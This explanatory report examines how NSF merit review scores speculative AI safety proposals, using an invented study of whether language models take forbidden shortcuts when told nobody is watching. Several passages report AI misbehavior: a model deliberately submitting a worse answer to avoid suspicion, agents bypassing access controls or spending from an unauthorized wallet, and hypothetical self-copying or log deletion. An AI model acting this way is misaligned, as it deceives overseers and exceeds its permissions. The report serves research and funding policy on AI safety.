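# How NSF merit review treats speculative and catastrophic-risk-motivated AI safety proposals

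## How NSF chooses what to fund, and what counts as a speculative AI safety proposal

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government's main agency for basic research and science education. Congress founded it in 1950 to promote scientific progress, public health, prosperity and national defense. Researchers, most of them at universities, apply for funding with written proposals. NSF chooses among these through merit review, in which outside experts rate the proposals and NSF staff decide which to fund.

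Some AI safety researchers want to study systems that could deceive their developers or escape human control. Reviewers may find such proposals far-fetched because the systems may not exist yet and the harm may never occur. Merit review might therefore screen out this work, or lead researchers to describe it as something more familiar, such as making current AI more reliable. NSF keeps declined proposals confidential, so nobody outside the agency can count them to find out whether this happens.

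### From funding call to award

A proposal usually answers a funding call, which NSF calls a solicitation. The call describes the research a program wants and may add its own review criteria. Researchers can also submit unsolicited proposals. The general rules are in the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*. The current edition, 24-1, has applied since May 2024. NSF expects to replace it in early 2027 with the *Guidance on Financial Assistance*, which was still a draft in November 2026. *Chapter III* of the guide's 2023 edition lays out the review steps, and NSF kept their order in the current edition.

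A program officer (a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff) first checks that the proposal is complete and follows the rules, and can return it without review if it does not. The program officer then picks the reviewers, usually three to ten people from outside NSF, though a 2025 NSF staff memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, lowered the minimum to two reviews. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer can ignore these requests. The guidelines call for reviewers with special knowledge of the subfields involved and some with a broader view, which leaves the program officer wide discretion. A proposal on deception by AI systems could go to people who study that topic, or to software security specialists who have never read a paper on it.

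Reviewers write their assessments individually. Many proposals also go to a panel of outside experts, who review a batch of proposals, may discuss them together, and then agree on a summary and a recommendation. The program officer decides other proposals on the written reviews alone, without discussion, which NSF calls triage.

After the reviews come in, the program officer recommends an award or a refusal to the division director, who heads the NSF unit that runs the program. (AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* describes some directorates replacing divisions with sections or clusters, so the title is becoming outdated there.) The scientific review normally ends with the division's approval, which can take six months to reach. A recommended award then goes to a grants officer, who reviews its business and financial aspects, generally within 30 days,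 and is the only official who can commit federal money.

Reviewers' ratings are advisory throughout the process. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the agency uses reviewers' input "along with other factors". For example, it may want different approaches to the same question, more capacity in a new research area, or a chance at a transformational advance, "with perhaps high risk". A program officer who is sympathetic to an unusual topic can therefore recommend a proposal that reviewers found odd or were lukewarm about, while a wary one has plenty of grounds to pass over a proposal they liked.

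How much discretion staff should have is disputed. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's review policy, wants program officers "empowered in decision-making and portfolio construction to the maximum extent possible". But by February 2026, NSF had only 65 percent of the staff it had a year earlier (Cobb, 2026). In its comments on the draft guidance, FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, urged NSF to keep peer review as the primary basis for awards and to limit review by senior leadership (summarized in Neely, 2026).

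### The two criteria

NSF judged proposals on one criterion in 1951 and on eleven in 1974, according to the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). Since a task force of 1995–97, it has used two, Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. NSF's page about funding decisions defines Intellectual Merit as a project's potential to "advance knowledge and understanding", in its own field or in others, and Broader Impacts as its potential to "benefit society and contribute to the achievement of specific, desired societal outcomes". Under the rules, a proposal must address both and neither is enough alone, but most NSF staff in a Board survey said they gave Intellectual Merit more weight.

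Reviewers apply the same five considerations to each criterion:

1. The potential benefit, which means new knowledge under Intellectual Merit and good to society under Broader Impacts.
2. How far the project explores creative, original or potentially transformative ideas.
3. Whether the plan is well reasoned and well organized, rests on a sound rationale, and includes a way to assess success.
4. How well qualified the person, team or organization is.
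5. Whether the researchers have adequate resources, at their own institution or through collaborators.

This wording doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but it doesn't rule out work on it. The University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities*, a guide for that university's applicants, lists desired societal outcomes including education, workforce, national security, economic competitiveness and "societal well-being". An applicant worried about loss of control over AI could argue that their work serves national security or societal well-being, but would have to develop the whole argument themselves. The guide's summary of what NSF supports in AI includes "trustworthy and ethical AI", which describes a different kind of project.

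The Board has proposed keeping two criteria but refining their definitions and renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits." In announcing the report, NSF (2025) described these changes as recommendations that the Board and the agency's leaders would still have to put into practice.

### AI safety and its neighbors

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the systems' own behavior. Building a monitor that halts an AI agent before it deletes a company's records would be an example. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.)

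Trustworthy AI is research on making AI systems robust, fair, explainable, private or reliable, usually in present-day uses. This includes finding and fixing flaws in how models learn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray rather than the features of the disease.

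Alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The same paper gives an example of an alignment failure, in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right through a level when the goal was to collect a coin. Højmark and colleagues use both this failure and the previous one to illustrate right outputs produced for wrong reasons, and a researcher with a method for catching such errors could write it up for either audience. That overlap makes it easy to reframe research, meaning to describe the same work with a different motive or in different words to suit a funder.

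An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming more briefly as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came close to this when it gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

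Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies.

A catastrophic-risk-motivated proposal aims mainly to reduce the chance of very large harm from advanced AI, whatever its methods. The definition is based on motive because researchers with different motives can use the same methods. For example, two researchers might propose to prove the same theorem, that a program cannot exceed its permissions, one out of concern about hospital equipment and the other about loss of control of AI.

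### Three meanings of "speculative"

When a reviewer calls a proposal of this kind speculative, the complaint could be any of three.

A proposal may be speculative because the risk it addresses is uncertain. Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI system, and informed people disagree widely. This uncertainty mostly affects the Broader Impacts criterion, because the benefit of preventing a harm depends on how likely the harm was to occur.

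A proposal can also be speculative because its method is untested and the project could fail. Much good science is speculative in this way, and NSF's rules invite it, at least on paper, by calling for original and potentially transformative concepts. But the same reviewers must also judge whether the plan is sound.

A proposal can also be speculative because the system it would study does not exist yet. A researcher who wants to learn how people could supervise an AI far more capable than any today has to work with a stand-in, such as a current model or a mathematical idealization. This makes the plan's success hard to assess, because the experiment may work perfectly on the stand-in and still leave open whether the result carries over. NSF's wording explicitly favors originality, but it includes no similar preference for studying systems that do not exist yet or risks that are uncertain.

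A proposal can have a speculative motivation or a speculative method without having both. For example, it might apply well-tested statistical methods to a model anyone can download, to study a danger that half the panel thinks is imaginary. Another might use an untried method to address a failure that everyone accepts is real.

Some of this work is no longer speculative in the sense of addressing an uncertain risk, because AI agents have already misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents by mid-October 2026. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet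 that its testers had not given it, and its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission. Researchers have also produced misbehavior in experiments. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents about what the automated grader, which does the scoring, rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it took the grader to reward.

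It is unclear how much this evidence bears on catastrophic risk. The o3 result comes from one training run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks, which Højmark and colleagues contrast with the long, complex work where failures would matter most. Anthropic has urged caution about its own audits of AI models because they were designed to find interesting failures and because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. This concern applies less to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that excludes evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior and still includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of them probably from real use. Such behavior may also become harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential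 misbehavior. A reviewer in late 2026 can therefore still doubt that AI will escape human control, but has much less reason to doubt that AI agents act against their developers' wishes, and a proposal to study why they do so needs no assumption about the far future.

### Where a proposal can drop out

Work of this kind can go missing from NSF's portfolio at four points.

A speculative AI safety proposal may never reach NSF, because researchers who expect a refusal, or who can get money elsewhere with less trouble, do not spend weeks on an application.

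A solicitation may define its subject in a way that excludes work on future or hypothetical systems. A speculative AI safety proposal may also not seem to fit any NSF program.

Reviewers may give a proposal low ratings, or a program officer may decline a well-rated one to balance the portfolio. The outcome is the same, and this report considers both cases.

NSF may instead fund the project under another description. The research then goes ahead, but the public record doesn't show its motive. This is a smaller loss than the others, unless the work changes to fit the funded description.

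Fixing the problem requires knowing which of these is at work, because more lenient reviewers would not help if researchers never wrote the proposals. Public data cannot distinguish them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers have 100 projects on loss of control that they would like NSF to fund, and NSF normally funds one in five of the proposals it reviews. With no other losses, the public would find 20 awards on the subject. Now suppose a heavy loss occurs at just one point.

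| Where the loss occurs | Submitted | Reviewed | Funded | Visible as work on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never submitted | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Excluded by the call | 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Marked down in review | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Funded under another description | 100 | 100 | 20 | 2 |

An outsider sees only the last column, which is the same in every row. In practice the different losses would occur together, and nobody knows the actual starting figure, which is assumed here to be 100.

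Even the last column is unclear, because an award's public abstract may not reflect how the proposal was framed. NSF publishes a title and abstract for each award, but program officers may ask the researcher to help write them after deciding to recommend funding. NSF's rules also require the abstract to justify the spending by explaining how the project serves the national interest. A proposal with ten pages on scheming could therefore end up with an abstract about reliable software. NSF will supply a copy of a funded proposal on request, minus personal and proprietary information. Comparing it with the abstract could reveal some of the reframing between the two, but not any that took place before the researcher applied.

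Much less information is public about declined proposals. NSF publishes its funding rates and the number of proposals it evaluates each year, but these figures don't show what the proposals were about. Its disclosure regulation, as copied on CustomsMobile, lists "research proposals prior to award" among the records it may withhold as information received in confidence. NSF withholds reviews even for projects it funded. In 2013 the chair of the House science committee asked for the reviews of five funded social science grants, and NSF refused but offered an explanation of why it had funded them, according to The Scientist's *NSF Refuses to Hand Over Reviews*.

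An essay in the newsletter of the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for better science funding, argues that without data on the proposals agencies turn down, nobody can tell whether high-risk ideas get a fair chance. The essay also disputes that the law requires agencies to keep those proposals secret. It cites a 1974 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that a noncommercial scientist's research design is not a trade secret, although the projects in that case had all won funding. It also argues that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 obliges agencies to share data on the full range of applications. In 2023, the National Academies complained that NSF had not given them data on all applicants for a review that Congress had ordered.

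Applicants face fewer restrictions. NSF sends them their reviews, with the reviewers' identities removed, along with any panel summary and the reasons for a refusal. Some researchers post their failed proposals. Open Grants, a volunteer database, held 290 proposals to more than a dozen funders around the world when the essay appeared, 65 of them listed as unfunded. But people who publish their rejections are not a random sample, and nobody seems to have assembled a collection of declined NSF proposals on AI risk. The remaining evidence addresses one point at a time. Anyone can read a call for proposals and see what it leaves out, and experimenters can vary how risky or novel a proposal looks and observe how reviewers respond.

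## A proposal on scheming scored against the two criteria

In an invented example, a computer science professor and two doctoral students propose to test whether language models behave differently when the context suggests that nobody is monitoring them. The example can show how NSF's wording applies to such a project, but not how often real reviewers would reject it.

The team applies under NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), a broad call with room for 400 to 600 awards a year. One of its eleven programs, Robust Intelligence, supports research to "understand and enable intelligent systems in complex, realistic contexts", which is general enough to cover the proposal. The call adds no review criteria, so reviewers would use only Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. Typical projects cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year. The team asks for $240,000 a year for three years,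 a total of $720,000.

In the first year the team writes 200 pairs of office tasks. Each task offers a forbidden shortcut, such as editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The two tasks in a pair differ only in what they imply about observation: in one, a note mentions that an engineer will read the log, and in the other, that logging is off. In the second year the team runs the tasks on five models that anyone can download, and compares how often each model takes the shortcut. In the third year it looks inside the models for a signal that tracks whether the model thinks someone is watching, and checks whether suppressing that signal closes the gap. (A 2023 call from NSF for research on AI safety gave a reason for this kind of inspection, which is that testing a model only from the outside can miss unexpected behavior.)

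The team writes its aim twice. The loss-of-control version reads:

> Advanced AI systems may learn to behave well only while people are watching. If such systems become capable enough to resist correction, people could permanently lose control of them. We will measure whether current models act differently when they infer that nobody is observing them, as a step toward detecting scheming before it becomes dangerous.

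The evaluation version reads:

> Companies and public agencies rely on tests to decide whether to deploy a language model. The tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way after deployment. We will measure how much current models change their behavior when they infer that nobody is observing them, and give evaluators a way to correct for it.

The tasks, models, budget and people are the same in both.

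### Originality, plan, people and resources

The loss-of-control version probably does better on originality, because whether a machine hides its intentions from its overseers is a newer question than whether software works as well in use as it did in testing. The evaluation version may look a little dated, since NSF was already inviting Robust Intelligence proposals on "how to ensure system behavior after deployment" in 2015. But the loss-of-control version's advantage is shrinking. AI companies now publish their own work on scheming, and a reviewer who follows it may ask what a university can add. The advantage also matters only if reviewers reward originality more than they penalize the risk that comes with it, and experimenters have tested whether they do.

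The evaluation version does better on the plan because it has an obvious way to assess success. Suppose a model takes the shortcut in 12 percent of 1,000 unwatched runs and 5 percent of 1,000 watched runs. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points if the runs are independent. The team can then check whether correcting for the gap helps evaluators predict the model's behavior on new tasks, and if it doesn't, the project has clearly failed.

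The loss-of-control version would produce the same numbers, but they don't measure progress toward the team's stated goal. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much a finding reduces the chance of losing control of AI. A 7-point gap in today's models might be an early warning or might have no bearing on more capable models. Reviewers would have grounds to object, since the call instructs them to consider how applicants "will know if they succeed".

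Preliminary data is also harder to supply for the loss-of-control version. A pilot study is one of the few things that can convince a skeptical reviewer that a plan will work, although it isn't among NSF's five considerations. Suppose the team has already tried 40 task pairs on two small models. This is direct evidence for the evaluation version, because people do deploy small models. It is evidence for the loss-of-control version only if small models are a good guide to far more capable ones, which don't exist yet and so can't be tested in a pilot. The published experiments on honesty in OpenAI's o3 help, but they still concern a model that people could correct.

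Reviewers may even judge the same three people differently depending on the project's stated goal. A publication record in software testing looks like the right background for improving evaluations, but it is less clear what background would suit preventing loss of control. NSF may also struggle to find reviewers who know, because, according to Cobb, it has reported difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies.

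Whether the resources are adequate also depends on the version of the proposal. Five downloadable models are enough to improve the testing of downloadable models, but a reviewer of the loss-of-control version could fairly object that the team can't inspect the internals of the models most worth worrying about.

### A rare disaster under Broader Impacts

That leaves the potential benefit, and the claimed benefit is vastly larger in the loss-of-control version. Preventing a disaster clearly counts as a benefit to society, but it is hard to decide how much credit to give for it.

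A simple estimate multiplies three numbers: the chance that the disaster happens without the project, the fraction by which the project reduces that chance, and the size of the loss. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the loss would be $10 trillion and the project would reduce the chance of disaster by one part in 100,000. Suppose also that reviewers disagree only about how likely the disaster is without the project.

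| Chance of the disaster | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar of grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $0.14 |
| 1% | $1 million | $1.39 |
| 10% | $10 million | $13.89 |

The expected benefit varies a hundredfold for the same research plan. It exceeds the project's cost only if the chance is above 0.72 percent. Nothing in the proposal can settle whether it is, and a reviewer probably had a fixed opinion on that before the proposal arrived. The other inputs are also guesses. If the project's effect on the risk could be ten times smaller or larger than assumed, the expected benefit could be anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million.

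Reviewers would also disagree about the value of the evaluation version, but by much less, perhaps a factor of three or five. AI agents have already acted against their developers' wishes, so no one has to estimate whether the problem will ever arise. A company choosing between two models could use the results as soon as the team published them.

NSF's rating scale puts proposals about rare disasters at a further disadvantage. Reviewers choose from five grades, from Excellent to Poor. Imagine three reviewers who put the chance of disaster at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, and suppose each is equally likely to be right. The average is 3.7 percent, which makes the expected benefit $3.7 million, about five times the cost of the grant. But if the three graded the proposal on this point alone, they might choose Poor, Good and Excellent, which average out to Good, and a proposal rated Good usually loses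 to others rated higher. The lowest grade offsets the highest, even though the most worried reviewer's estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the expected benefit. And because Excellent is the top grade, a reviewer who already chose it couldn't grade the proposal any higher if the disaster were ten times as bad. The program officer doesn't have to average the grades, and could treat the disagreement as a reason to examine the proposal more closely.

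NSF's principles also call for assessing funded projects with "appropriate metrics", though NSF accepts that the broader effects of small projects may be easier to judge in aggregate. A single team therefore doesn't have to prove that it averted a harm, but aggregation doesn't help much when the harm is rare. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, then 99 times out of 100 no disaster happens whether or not NSF funds the work, so even the outcomes of a hundred projects would usually not show whether the projects were useful.

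The team can work around this problem because NSF lets applicants meet Broader Impacts through activities connected to the research as well as through its results. Both versions of the proposal could offer a graduate course and a public set of test tasks, and a reviewer who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still give credit for these. The loss-of-control version might then get a respectable mark for Broader Impacts, but for reasons that have little to do with why the team wants to do the work.

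### What NSF's staff say about the criteria

The best argument for the loss-of-control version is the size of the benefit, which falls under Broader Impacts, the criterion that NSF staff tend to weigh less. In a National Science Board survey of staff, 61 percent of respondents said they put more weight on Intellectual Merit, 34 percent weighted the two equally, and 5 percent put more weight on Broader Impacts. Ninety-six percent thought it was clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, but only 53 percent thought the same of Broader Impacts.

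The weighting can decide which version scores higher. Suppose a reviewer gives the loss-of-control version 6 out of 10 for Intellectual Merit and 9 for Broader Impacts, and the evaluation version 8 and 6. With equal weights, the loss-of-control version leads by 7.5 to 7. If Intellectual Merit counts double, the evaluation version leads by 7.3 to 7. NSF uses no such formula, and reviewers give each proposal a single summary rating, so an applicant may never learn how a reviewer weighted the criteria.

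The survey is small, with 204 responses to the question on weight and 232 to the one on clarity, according to National Science Board slides from February 2026. If the respondents were a random sample of staff, the margin of error on the 61 and 53 percent figures would be six or seven points, so the share who find Broader Impacts clear could be just under half. Neither the slides nor the Board's two-page summary gives a response rate or separates program officers from staff who never recommend an award. Respondents were also describing their own habits, and the figures cover NSF staff, not the outside reviewers who write the ratings. The Board's commission gathered other evidence, including from focus groups, listening sessions and a public request for information, according to *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), a report from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies.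 Still, the survey is better evidence that staff find Broader Impacts hard to judge than of how much any proposal loses as a result.

Just over half of NSF staff agreed that the agency's staff and reviewers are representative enough for merit review to achieve its goals, according to National Science Board slides from April 2026. The Board wants more reviewers from industry, among other places. Reviewers who have seen AI agents misbehave at work could help the loss-of-control version, but those with a product to ship might equally prefer the evaluation version.

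COSSA, an association of social science societies, says in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* that the commission's report came out on December 17, 2025, two days after NSF's new review rules took effect. The report proposes renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits", which is easier to understand but doesn't make a 1 percent chance easier to estimate. The Board also emphasized "delivering" benefits, especially for national security and economic competitiveness, which is awkward wording for research whose benefit would be preventing a disaster.

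The Board's proposal to clarify how reviewers consider "novel research and approaches" looks more useful for this team, since the loss-of-control version's advantage under Intellectual Merit is its originality. Its usefulness would depend on the wording. An instruction to reward untested methods would help little, because the team's motive is unusual but its methods are fairly ordinary. NSF also mentioned plans to encourage bolder research and the verification of earlier results when it announced the report. The emphasis on verification could suit both versions, as the team could present its study as an independent check on what AI companies have reported about their own models.

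It is unclear how much of this will happen. On April 24, 2026, the Trump administration fired all 22 members of the Board without explanation, as Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported. NSF's leaders have kept some of the same aims. Writing as the agency's acting head in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) promised new measures to identify novel research and said NSF would match the type of support to a project's "risk profile". Stone also described funding for researchers to pursue their own ideas "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". If reviewers took that literally, the team would have less need to promise better evaluations, but the size of the disaster it hopes to prevent would also count for less.

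### The case for asking for a testable plan

The loss-of-control version deserves to lose some of the points it loses, so merit review isn't simply biased against it. In *Merit Review*, Reed (2025), who chaired the Board when it began its study, defends the principle that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and explains it as "Show me the data." A public agency that funded proposals by expected benefit, calculated from the applicant's own numbers, would reward exaggeration. An applicant who put the chance of disaster at 10 percent would get a hundred times the credit of a more cautious colleague who proposed the same experiment but said 0.1 percent. People who study asteroids or engineered viruses could exaggerate in the same way. Reviewers can't check such numbers, but they can judge whether an experiment would distinguish between two explanations.

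This defense is weaker where the data can't exist yet. The team is asking for money to find out something relevant to whether a disaster could happen, not claiming that one will. If only well-supported worries could be studied, the others would never gain support. Here a pilot is cheap and today's models are available, so reviewers can reasonably expect some data. But a project on how people might supervise systems much more capable than themselves has no equivalent pilot to run, and requiring data could prevent it from being funded however well the researchers had planned it.

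Rewriting the aim can also improve the study. An early draft of the loss-of-control version might promise to find out "whether models scheme", but a model could take more shortcuts when logging is off for other reasons. It may have inferred that it is in a practice environment where shortcuts do no harm, or the note about logging may have distracted it. To write the evaluation version, the team has to say exactly what it will count and who will use the result. That would probably lead it to add a third set of tasks, with a note of the same length about something irrelevant, and to check that the models noticed whether anyone was watching. Both additions would strengthen the loss-of-control version too, so a reviewer's complaint about vagueness would help the team if it prompted them.

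### What rewording changes in the research

At first, the new wording does not change the experiments or the models' outputs, and a researcher who worries about loss of control can use the published results even if the paper never mentions it. The wording begins to affect the research when the team has to make choices that the proposal left open.

One choice the team faces is which failures to count. An evaluator mostly wants to know about failures that users will meet often, such as skipped steps and faked test results. Someone worried about loss of control cares more about a model that disables its own monitoring, even if it almost never does so. These interests call for different experiments, because rare failures take many more runs to detect. If a model disables its monitoring once in 10,000 unwatched runs, 1,000 runs will miss the behavior about 90 percent of the time. The team would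 need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the team designed its study around average failure rates, it could therefore accurately report finding no attempts to escape oversight, but that result would be almost useless to people worried about such attempts.

The team faces another choice in the third year. Suppose it finds a large gap in ordinary shortcuts and, in one model, two odd cases in which the model deleted its log, but has money to follow up only one of these findings properly. The evaluation version of the proposal favors studying the large gap, where a correction would help the most users, while the loss-of-control version favors studying the deleted logs. The team could change course to some extent, but NSF expects researchers to carry out the activities they described and requires annual progress reports. Students also need papers that fit the project's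 stated subject.

The team can avoid most of this drawback if it anticipates it. Evaluators have their own reasons to care about rare, severe failures, since one deleted log could hide a great deal of damage. The evaluation version could therefore include the 30,000 runs and set aside part of the third year to investigate unexplained attempts to evade monitoring, without requiring reviewers to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. This works because the experiment uses models that exist now. A team that wanted to study only the supervision of future systems would need a different experiment to make the same promise.

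## Experiments on whether reviewers mark down risky and novel proposals

How much the loss-of-control version would benefit from its originality depends on how reviewers respond to novelty and risk. Researchers have tested this by sending the same proposals to new reviewers, assigning proposals to reviewers at random, showing reviewers made-up scores attributed to colleagues, and tracking which grants an agency renewed. Most of this work comes from medicine, and none of the studies below concerns AI safety.

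### How much depends on who reviews

Luck affects the outcome of every proposal, whatever its subject. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon measured that luck with NSF proposals in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Science, 1981). According to Harnad's *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985), they took 150 proposals on which NSF had recently decided, 25 funded and 25 declined in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then sent the proposals to new reviewers. Both NSF and the committee used about four reviewers per proposal.

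Cole, Cole and Simon ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average rating, once with NSF's reviewers and once with the new ones. A quarter of the proposals landed in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which they called a "reversal". Chance alone would have reversed half, so they concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

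Harnad considers the word "reversal" misleading. The new reviewers made no funding decisions, and NSF's staff also read the written comments and never had to fund exactly half of a batch. The count of reversals also adds nothing to the correlation between the old and new average ratings, which ran from 0.60 to 0.66 in the three fields (0 would mean no agreement and 1 perfect agreement). If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 implies that about 28 percent of proposals will move between the top and bottom halves.

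That correlation depends on how many people review each proposal, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. Applying the standard formula for this to the 1981 result gives a rough idea of how much the number matters:

| Reviewers per proposal | Correlation between two sets of reviewers | Proposals that change halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 20% |

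The 2025 staff memo that lowered NSF's minimum to two reviews therefore probably leaves more to luck.

Luck of this kind doesn't disadvantage any particular type of research. The new reviewers gave ratings about 7 percent lower on average, perhaps because they knew the ratings wouldn't count, but the study found no systematic bias in how NSF had chosen its own reviewers. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Cole later attributed the disagreement to a lack of consensus at the research frontier of every discipline. UW–Madison reports that in a detailed simulation of review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, different reviewers of the same proposals did not agree at all. An alignment researcher therefore can't infer much from one rejection, since a proposal on any subject might have won funding with different reviewers.

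### Novel ideas and expert reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment, run inside a real grant competition, on whether reviewers mark down novelty. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease, with $2,500 for each of the top 12 and a chance to compete later for larger grants, and received 150. The researchers assigned 15 proposals at random to each of 142 faculty members, who scored their likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

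A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, give or take about 1.3, after adjusting for the applicants' publication records and other differences. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty.

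This is weaker evidence than the experiment's 2,130 scores might suggest. The researchers could randomize which reviewers scored each proposal, but not how novel it was, so the novel proposals may have been worse in ways that the adjustments missed. They also had the necessary background data only for applicants from the school, which left 689 scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth is perhaps ten. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas outside their knowledge, but accept that very novel projects may really have poorer prospects on average.

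Their result on expertise is firmer because it rests on random assignment. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, apparently because experts notice more faults. On the invented AI proposal, for example, a specialist in AI deception might see that the team needs a control task with an irrelevant note, while a reviewer from another field would miss it. Finding reviewers who know alignment would therefore not necessarily raise the proposal's scores. But all the reviewers in the experiment were medical researchers, so it can't show how a specialist's scores would compare with those of someone who thinks the whole subject is science fiction. By contrast, an earlier study of NIH, which Boudreau and colleagues discuss, found that proposals citing members of the review committee were more likely to win. NIH's committees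 know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together, which might explain the difference.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that NIH was more likely to renew grants that had produced more novel research. They counted a keyword pair as novel if it had first appeared in the literature within the previous three years, so work on a topic that others had recently opened could also count as novel. Reviewers may like recent topics but still resist ideas with no precedent. If so, work on AI scheming should be getting easier to fund, because AI companies have now published enough of it to make the topic recognizable.

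### Risky research and grant renewals

Azoulay and Greenblatt mainly wanted to study risk, which they distinguish from novelty. One of their examples is the 1980s hypothesis that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. It contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the experiment to test it was straightforward. The invented AI proposal is similar because its premise might startle a panel, but its methods would not.

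They had no access to declined applications, so they checked whether NIH renewed its standard research grant after each of 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45 percent of the time. They looked for signs of risk-taking in the papers each grant had produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, adjusting for researcher, institution and field.

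| Sign of risk-taking | How they measured it | Lower renewal rate for the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citations between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's work without citing what it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the researcher | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other funded researcher in the same review group had proposed | 4.0 points |

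The sample is far larger than in any of the experiments, and the stakes for the applicants were real. However, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice that a researcher makes in advance, but they had to infer it from results. A grant that produced one celebrated paper and one that nobody cited counts as risky, and reviewers who refused to renew it may have been penalizing the failure they could see rather than the decision to propose something that might fail. Adjusting for the number and quality of the papers shrank some of the gaps but didn't remove them. The data also don't distinguish researchers whom NIH turned down for renewal from those who never applied.

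The study also leaves out everyone who failed to win a first grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt expect the true penalty to be larger because reviewers had already accepted every project in the sample once. In an earlier policy paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed that NIH check this against its own application records. Until someone does, the size of any penalty at the first award remains a guess, and most new alignment projects would need a first award.

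Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think NIH held risky projects to too high a standard, though a higher standard than for other projects might be right. First, the penalty for risk was generally larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know least and so have most to learn. Second, among grants that NIH renewed, patents more often cited the later work of risk-takers, which suggests that risk-takers had needed to be better to win renewal. On the measure of extreme outcomes, this second pattern reversed after adjusting for how productive the grant had been. Patents are a poor guide for AI safety, however, because the main benefit of preventing a disaster would never appear in one.

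In the experiment described in *Peer review* (2022), reviewers read mock comments attributed to a proposal's main reviewers. The researchers varied the risks and weaknesses in these comments. The scores tracked a proposal's risks more closely than its strengths. However, the reviewers never saw a full proposal, and people may dwell on risks when a summary lists them in a few lines.

In another paper for Brookings (2023), Stephan and Franzoni write that a common explanation for NIH's caution is its heavy emphasis on preliminary findings. Applicants who must show that an idea works before getting money to try it will tend to propose ideas that are already partly proven. On this account, reviewers may favor safe projects because only those can supply the evidence they ask for, not because they dislike bold ideas.

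### When reviewers disagree

Suppose three reviewers use NSF's five grades, with Poor as 1 and Excellent as 5. Proposal A scores 4, 4 and 4, and proposal B scores 5, 5 and 1. A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.67, although two of the three reviewers rate B higher.

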